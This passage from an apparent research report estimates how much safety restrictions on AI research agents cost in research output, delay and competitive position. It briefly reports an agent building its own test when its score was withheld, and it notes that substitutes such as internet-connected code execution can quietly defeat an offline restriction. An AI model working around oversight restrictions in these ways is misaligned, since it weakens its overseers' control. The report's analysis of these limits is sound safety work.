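The time needed to check research varies greatly between kinds of work. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent devising them. They warn that this could change if agents learn to pursue high scores with methods nobody can understand. For conceptual work, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate each of about 50 arguments, then discuss them for seven or eight hours in total. If everyone attended throughout, the discussion alone took between half a person-hour and one person-hour per argument. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers because grading each one takes an expert on its exact question days of work.

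AI reviewers might save some of this time. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later named, but listed the fatal ones among dozens of minor complaints. They were also too generous. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study doesn't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one. They could help a team discard weak drafts, but someone would still have to read the rest.

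Reviewers miss some errors, and a false safety result that they accept can do more harm than a sound one does good. Suppose a team accepts ten results, two of them wrong, and each wrong one sets the team back by as much as three sound ones advance it. The net gain is 8 − 6 = 2. If a restriction leaves the team with five sound results and one wrong one, the net gain is still 5 − 3 = 2. Counting accepted results would show a 40% loss even though the team is no worse off.

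## When a restricted model is still worth using

A loss in accepted results or GPU-hours applies to only one activity. To decide whether to keep using a restricted model, a developer has to work out how that loss affects research as a whole, then compare the result with the alternatives, usually an older model or people working without AI.

### From code to research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa uses a simple economic model to estimate what the increase in code implies for research.

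Suppose research output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_c$ and on the amount of everything else $q_o$, such as reading, thinking and writing. Before AI, coding took a share $b$ of a researcher's time. The standard Cobb-Douglas formula combines the two:

$$Y = q_c^{\,b}\, q_o^{\,1-b}$$

Under this formula, the best share of time to spend on coding is always $b$, however fast coding becomes. The hours left for other work therefore don't change, and neither does $q_o$. If AI multiplies code output by $M$, the uplift in research output is

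$$U = \frac{(M q_c)^b\, q_o^{\,1-b}}{q_c^{\,b}\, q_o^{\,1-b}} = M^b$$

Kwa sets $b$ at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people he asked. With $M = 8$, research output rises 2.83 times.

Now suppose a restriction halves $M$ to 4. The uplift falls to 2.0, and there are two ways to express the loss:

$$\text{share of all output} = 1-\frac{2.0}{2.83} = 29\% \qquad\qquad \text{share of what AI added} = \frac{2.83-2.0}{2.83-1} = 45\%$$

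The 29% is the productivity cost defined earlier and the figure to use when planning how much research will get done. The 45% is the share of the benefit of having AI that the restrictions remove. This share reaches 100% when the restricted model is no better than no model at all.

Halving code output always costs 29% of the total in this model, but the other figure depends on how much AI was helping to begin with:

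| Code output, before and after the restriction | Research uplift | Share of all output lost | Share of AI's contribution lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times to 4 times | 2.83 to 2.00 | 29% | 45% |
| 4 times to 2 times | 2.00 to 1.41 | 29% | 59% |
| 2 times to 1 times | 1.41 to 1.00 | 29% | 100% |

The loss also depends on how much of the job is coding. Halving code output reduces research output by 13% for someone who spent 20% of their time coding before AI, and by 43% for someone who spent 80%. A restriction on coding agents would therefore hurt a team that builds training methods much more than one that writes conceptual arguments.

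### When other work is the bottleneck

Cobb-Douglas fixes how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets this vary through a number $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$ it reduces to Cobb-Douglas. With a lower $\sigma$, code is of little use without more of the other work, and with a higher one, code can largely replace it. If AI makes each hour of coding $g$ times as productive, then

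$$U = \left[\,b\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-b)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

$M$ and $g$ can differ because people change how they spend their time. If $\sigma$ is low, they respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and more on the tasks that now limit their progress. An eightfold rise in code then requires a much larger rise in coding speed.

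Every row of the table starts from the same eightfold rise in code. The last two columns give the loss from two restrictions, calculated with Kwa's equations.

| $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up | Research uplift | Loss if coding speed halves | Loss if code output halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.75 | 13% | 22% |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.83 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.91 | 41% | 36% |

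Kwa's main finding is that the uplift hardly depends on $\sigma$. The loss from a restriction depends on it much more, especially when the developer knows only that coding has become half as fast. Measuring code output after people have adjusted to the restriction gives a narrower range of estimates, because output already reflects how they reallocated their time. Kwa prefers code output to coding speed for the same reason.

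In the extreme case, $\sigma = 0$, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{b/g + (1-b)}$$

With $b = 0.5$, output can at most double, even if coding takes no time. Cutting the coding speed-up from 8 times to 4 times lowers the uplift from 1.78 to 1.60, a loss of only 10%. Kwa rules this case out because it would also have limited code output to doubling, and code output rose eightfold. That argument works only if people wrote the extra code because the research needed it.

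Anthropic says that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and that its staff have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. A restriction that slowed the coding agents slightly might shorten the review queue with very little loss of research.

### Verbose code, useless code and scarce chips

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times and the uplift to about 2.1. He doubts that verbosity explains much more. Code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within about half a year, and AI was already writing most of it at the start of that period.

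Verbose AI code affects the estimated loss from a restriction less than it affects the estimated uplift. If AI code is equally verbose with and without the restriction, the verbosity factor cancels and the loss is still 29% of all output. The loss as a share of AI's contribution rises from 45% to 56%, because AI was contributing less than it seemed.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching agents run and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. METR (2026) separated speed from value in its survey because people using AI take on such extra work. Under a restriction, they would presumably drop the least useful code first, so the research lost by halving the number of lines could be well under 29%.

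Nate Rush, a METR colleague, thinks these problems could leave only about 2.5 times as much real code as without AI. Halving code output would then reduce research uplift from about 1.6 to 1.12. That would still be a loss of 29% of all research output, but 80% of what AI added.

Research also needs chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the speed of AI research as

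$$\text{research speed} \propto (\text{speed of staff})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for experiments})^{0.45}$$

A restriction that halves code output lowers the uplift for staff from 2.83 to 2.0, which cuts researchers' output by 29%. With the same chips, research is then 1.46 times as fast instead of 1.77 times, a drop of 17%. The exponents are guesses. According to the post, values from 0.3 to 0.7 for the staff exponent are somewhat plausible, and these would put the drop in research speed anywhere from 10% to 22%.

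A limit on reasoning affects the other half of the formula if it makes the agent choose worse experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier measures time on the same hardware, so Opus 5.0's 55% loss at low effort is like running its experiments on a chip that is 55% slower. Slower chips and fewer chips have the same effect in the formula. If the agent designs all the experiments, the formula implies that research slows by about 30%.

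Researchers disagree about whether faster staff can make up for scarce chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two estimates. In one, research labour and computing power replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly replace each other at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labour, chips for experiments and chips for running the AI could each become the bottleneck. A developer who knows which one is scarce can restrict something else. If a team's experiments already wait days for a GPU, slower coding agents may not delay its research at all, but an agent that wastes GPU time delays it by the full amount wasted.

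### Two break-even rules

Against people working without AI, the restricted model has to produce a net gain. If $U_r$ is its uplift and checking its work takes a share $c$ of the staff's time, the condition is

$$U_r\,(1-c) > 1$$

With an uplift of 2.0, the model is worth using as long as checking takes less than half of everyone's time. With Rush's more sceptical numbers, which give an uplift of 1.12, the limit is about 11%. The gain must also justify any remaining risk, which a team could avoid by using no AI.

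METR (2026) thinks the uplift estimates from its second trial are probably lower bounds, because many developers now refuse to work without AI. If a restricted model passes the test using a lower-bound estimate, we can treat it as worth using, but a model that falls short may still be worth using.

A restricted model is worth using instead of an older model only if it provides more uplift at the same level of risk. To apply this rule, a developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, find the lightest limits that keep each model within that level, and compare the models' uplift under those limits. The older model may need some limits too. If a limit doesn't reduce the restricted model's risk, that model fails the test, however little research is lost.

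TasteVal has the figures for one such choice, between Opus 5.0 at low effort and two of its predecessors at maximum effort:

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 |
| Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 (0.39–0.93) | 0.92 (0.72–1.16) | 19 |
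| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 (0.42–1.09) | 46 |

If a developer considers Opus 4.8 at maximum effort as safe as Opus 5.0 at low effort, Opus 4.8 is the better choice, because the restricted Opus 5.0 is 31% less efficient with GPU time and its final results are 9% worse. If the developer considers only Opus 4.7 that safe, the restricted Opus 5.0 is better, by 16% on GPU efficiency and 23% on final results. It also proposes fewer than half as many experiments, so people or monitors have less to check.

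The intervals are too wide to be confident in either choice, although the actual uncertainty is somewhat smaller, as it was for the effort settings. The table also leaves out risk, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5.0 at low effort is as safe as either older model.

### The loss as a delay

Developers often find a delay easier to judge than a percentage. If the best models' multiplier doubles every $D$ months, a restriction that lowers a model's multiplier from $m$ to $m_r$ sets it back by

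$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{m}{m_r}\right)$$

For Opus 5.0 at low effort, the delay is $3.0 \times \log_2(1.29/0.58)$, or about 3.5 months, as mentioned earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn's interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the delay could be 2 to 6 months even if both multipliers were exact.

Converting losses into months of delay also helps reconcile the two ways of scoring TasteVal. Low effort reduces the compute multiplier by 55% and the performance multiplier by only 17%, but the performance multiplier takes 14.6 months to double. A 17% loss is therefore a delay of about 4 months, close to the 3.5 months calculated from the compute multiplier.

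A delay calculated this way is the age of the unrestricted model that would do equally well, not how late a project will finish. For example, a project whose speed depends on the compute multiplier might last six months with no restriction. With restrictions, it would take 8.8 months if the team keeps upgrading to better models, each with the same proportional loss, or 13.3 months if the team has to use one model throughout.

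Growth in computing power reduces the effect of a restriction in the same way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of the laboratory's chips that goes to capability research slows progress by 29% at any given date and level of capability. The laboratory still finishes in 22.1 months because its stock of chips doubles every six months, so it has more of them when it reaches the hardest stages later.

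Converting a research loss into months of delay is reliable only while the trend holds. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier took 14 months to double, so the same 55% loss would have meant a delay of 16 months. If progress slows again, today's restriction will mean a longer delay even if the runs don't change. The restriction could itself slow progress, because limiting the agents that help build the next model could delay that model.

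Newer models may also lose more under the same cap, as they did with token budgets on several benchmarks. The delay would then grow with each release. For work that no model can yet do, such as designing evaluations that experts find useful, there is no trend for converting the loss into a delay.

### Cheap substitutes

A restriction reduces research output only slightly when the agent can easily replace what it has lost. If replacing a blocked tool takes 10% more of whatever resource the team is short of, and the replacement is as good, the restriction can't reduce output by more than $1 - 1/1.1$, or about 9%. However, the replacement may also bring back the danger the restriction was meant to prevent.

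When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, Opus 5.0 built its own test from public data. Whether such a test undermines the restriction depends on what the restriction was for. If a developer withholds a score to stop an agent from extracting the hidden answers, a home-made test does no harm, because it doesn't contain those answers. If the developer wants to keep the agent from working out how its overseers will judge it, a good home-made test partly defeats the restriction.

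A saved library of papers can replace web search for most of an agent's reading, and the agent still can't send anything out. If an agent instead loses its browser but can run code on an internet-connected machine, it can fetch the same papers and also send data anywhere. The measured loss of productivity might be near zero in both cases, but only the agent with the saved library is offline.

A small measured loss is reassuring only if the developer has also checked what the agent used in place of the restricted compute and tools. The best substitutes supply the information the research needs through a channel that people control. For example, a researcher can fetch papers on request, though the restriction then also takes up some of the researcher's time.

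### Competition and the price a developer will pay

Even if a restriction passes both rules, a developer may reject it because its rivals don't have the same restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this as a contest. Each laboratory buys computing power and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$:

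$$p = B X_p^{\,\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\,\alpha}\, p^{-\theta} \qquad\qquad \text{chance of winning} = \frac{p}{\text{sum of all laboratories' } p}$$

Here $s$ is the odds that the laboratory does not cause a disaster, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive it is at each kind of work. The exponent $\theta$ is the safety tax. When it is high, safety becomes much harder as performance rises.

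A leading laboratory can accept more restraint because, under the formula for winning, the same restriction lowers its chance of winning by less. Suppose a restriction cuts one laboratory's performance by 29% and its only rival does not respond. If the two performed equally before the restriction, the restricted laboratory's chance of winning falls from 50% to 41%, a relative loss of 17%. If it had three times the rival's performance, its chance falls from 75% to 68%, a relative loss of 9%. If both laboratories accept the same restriction, neither's chance changes.

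In Jensen and colleagues' simulations, a laboratory with an overwhelming advantage spends heavily on safety, while close rivals skimp on it. A small lead can be worse than none because, as the plain-language summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* explains, the laboratory slightly behind may give up safety to catch up.

The model also shows when making computing power scarcer for everyone would improve safety. Doubling a laboratory's spending on both performance and safety multiplies the odds of safety, $s$, by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, that lowers the odds by 16% if $\theta = 1.5$ and raises them by 19% if $\theta = 0.5$. More expensive chips therefore make identical laboratories safer only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$, which means that extra computing power increases the difficulty of securing systems faster than it helps to secure them. Capping every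 laboratory's research computing at the same level would plausibly have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many settings but did not prove them. Discounts for laboratories that pass a safety audit would probably work better than changing the price alone, according to the summary.

In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories race at full speed, and a laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard of a catastrophe by at least 0.083. (For small values, cumulative hazard is about the same as probability.) If the laboratories weren't competing for commercial leadership, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose to race this fast, so the elevenfold gap illustrates the effect of competition but doesn't estimate its size. It does suggest that developers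 may refuse restrictions that they would accept if everyone else had to accept them too.

Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people respond to a rival in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. They chose it more after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, and the 338 participants were not making decisions for real AI companies. But if developers behave similarly, showing them that their competitors have adopted a restriction may persuade them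 more than telling them that it greatly reduces risk.

Current agreements don't provide that assurance. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also says a pause by only one company would achieve much less.

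Restricting only the agents that do safety research is easier to accept, because it doesn't directly slow a company's products or its next model. It slows safety research instead, though the company can make up for some of the loss with more chips. At low effort, Opus 5.0 needs 2.2 times as much GPU time to reach the same result. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a laboratory starts with 5% of its computing power in safety research, 50% in capability research and 45% serving customers. To offset the restriction, it would have to raise the safety share to about 11%, assuming that extra chips are as good as extra hours, which they often aren't when each experiment depends on the last. Taking the extra 6 percentage points from capability research would delay the next model. Taking them from customers would avoid that delay but reduce the computing power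 that serves them by about 13%.
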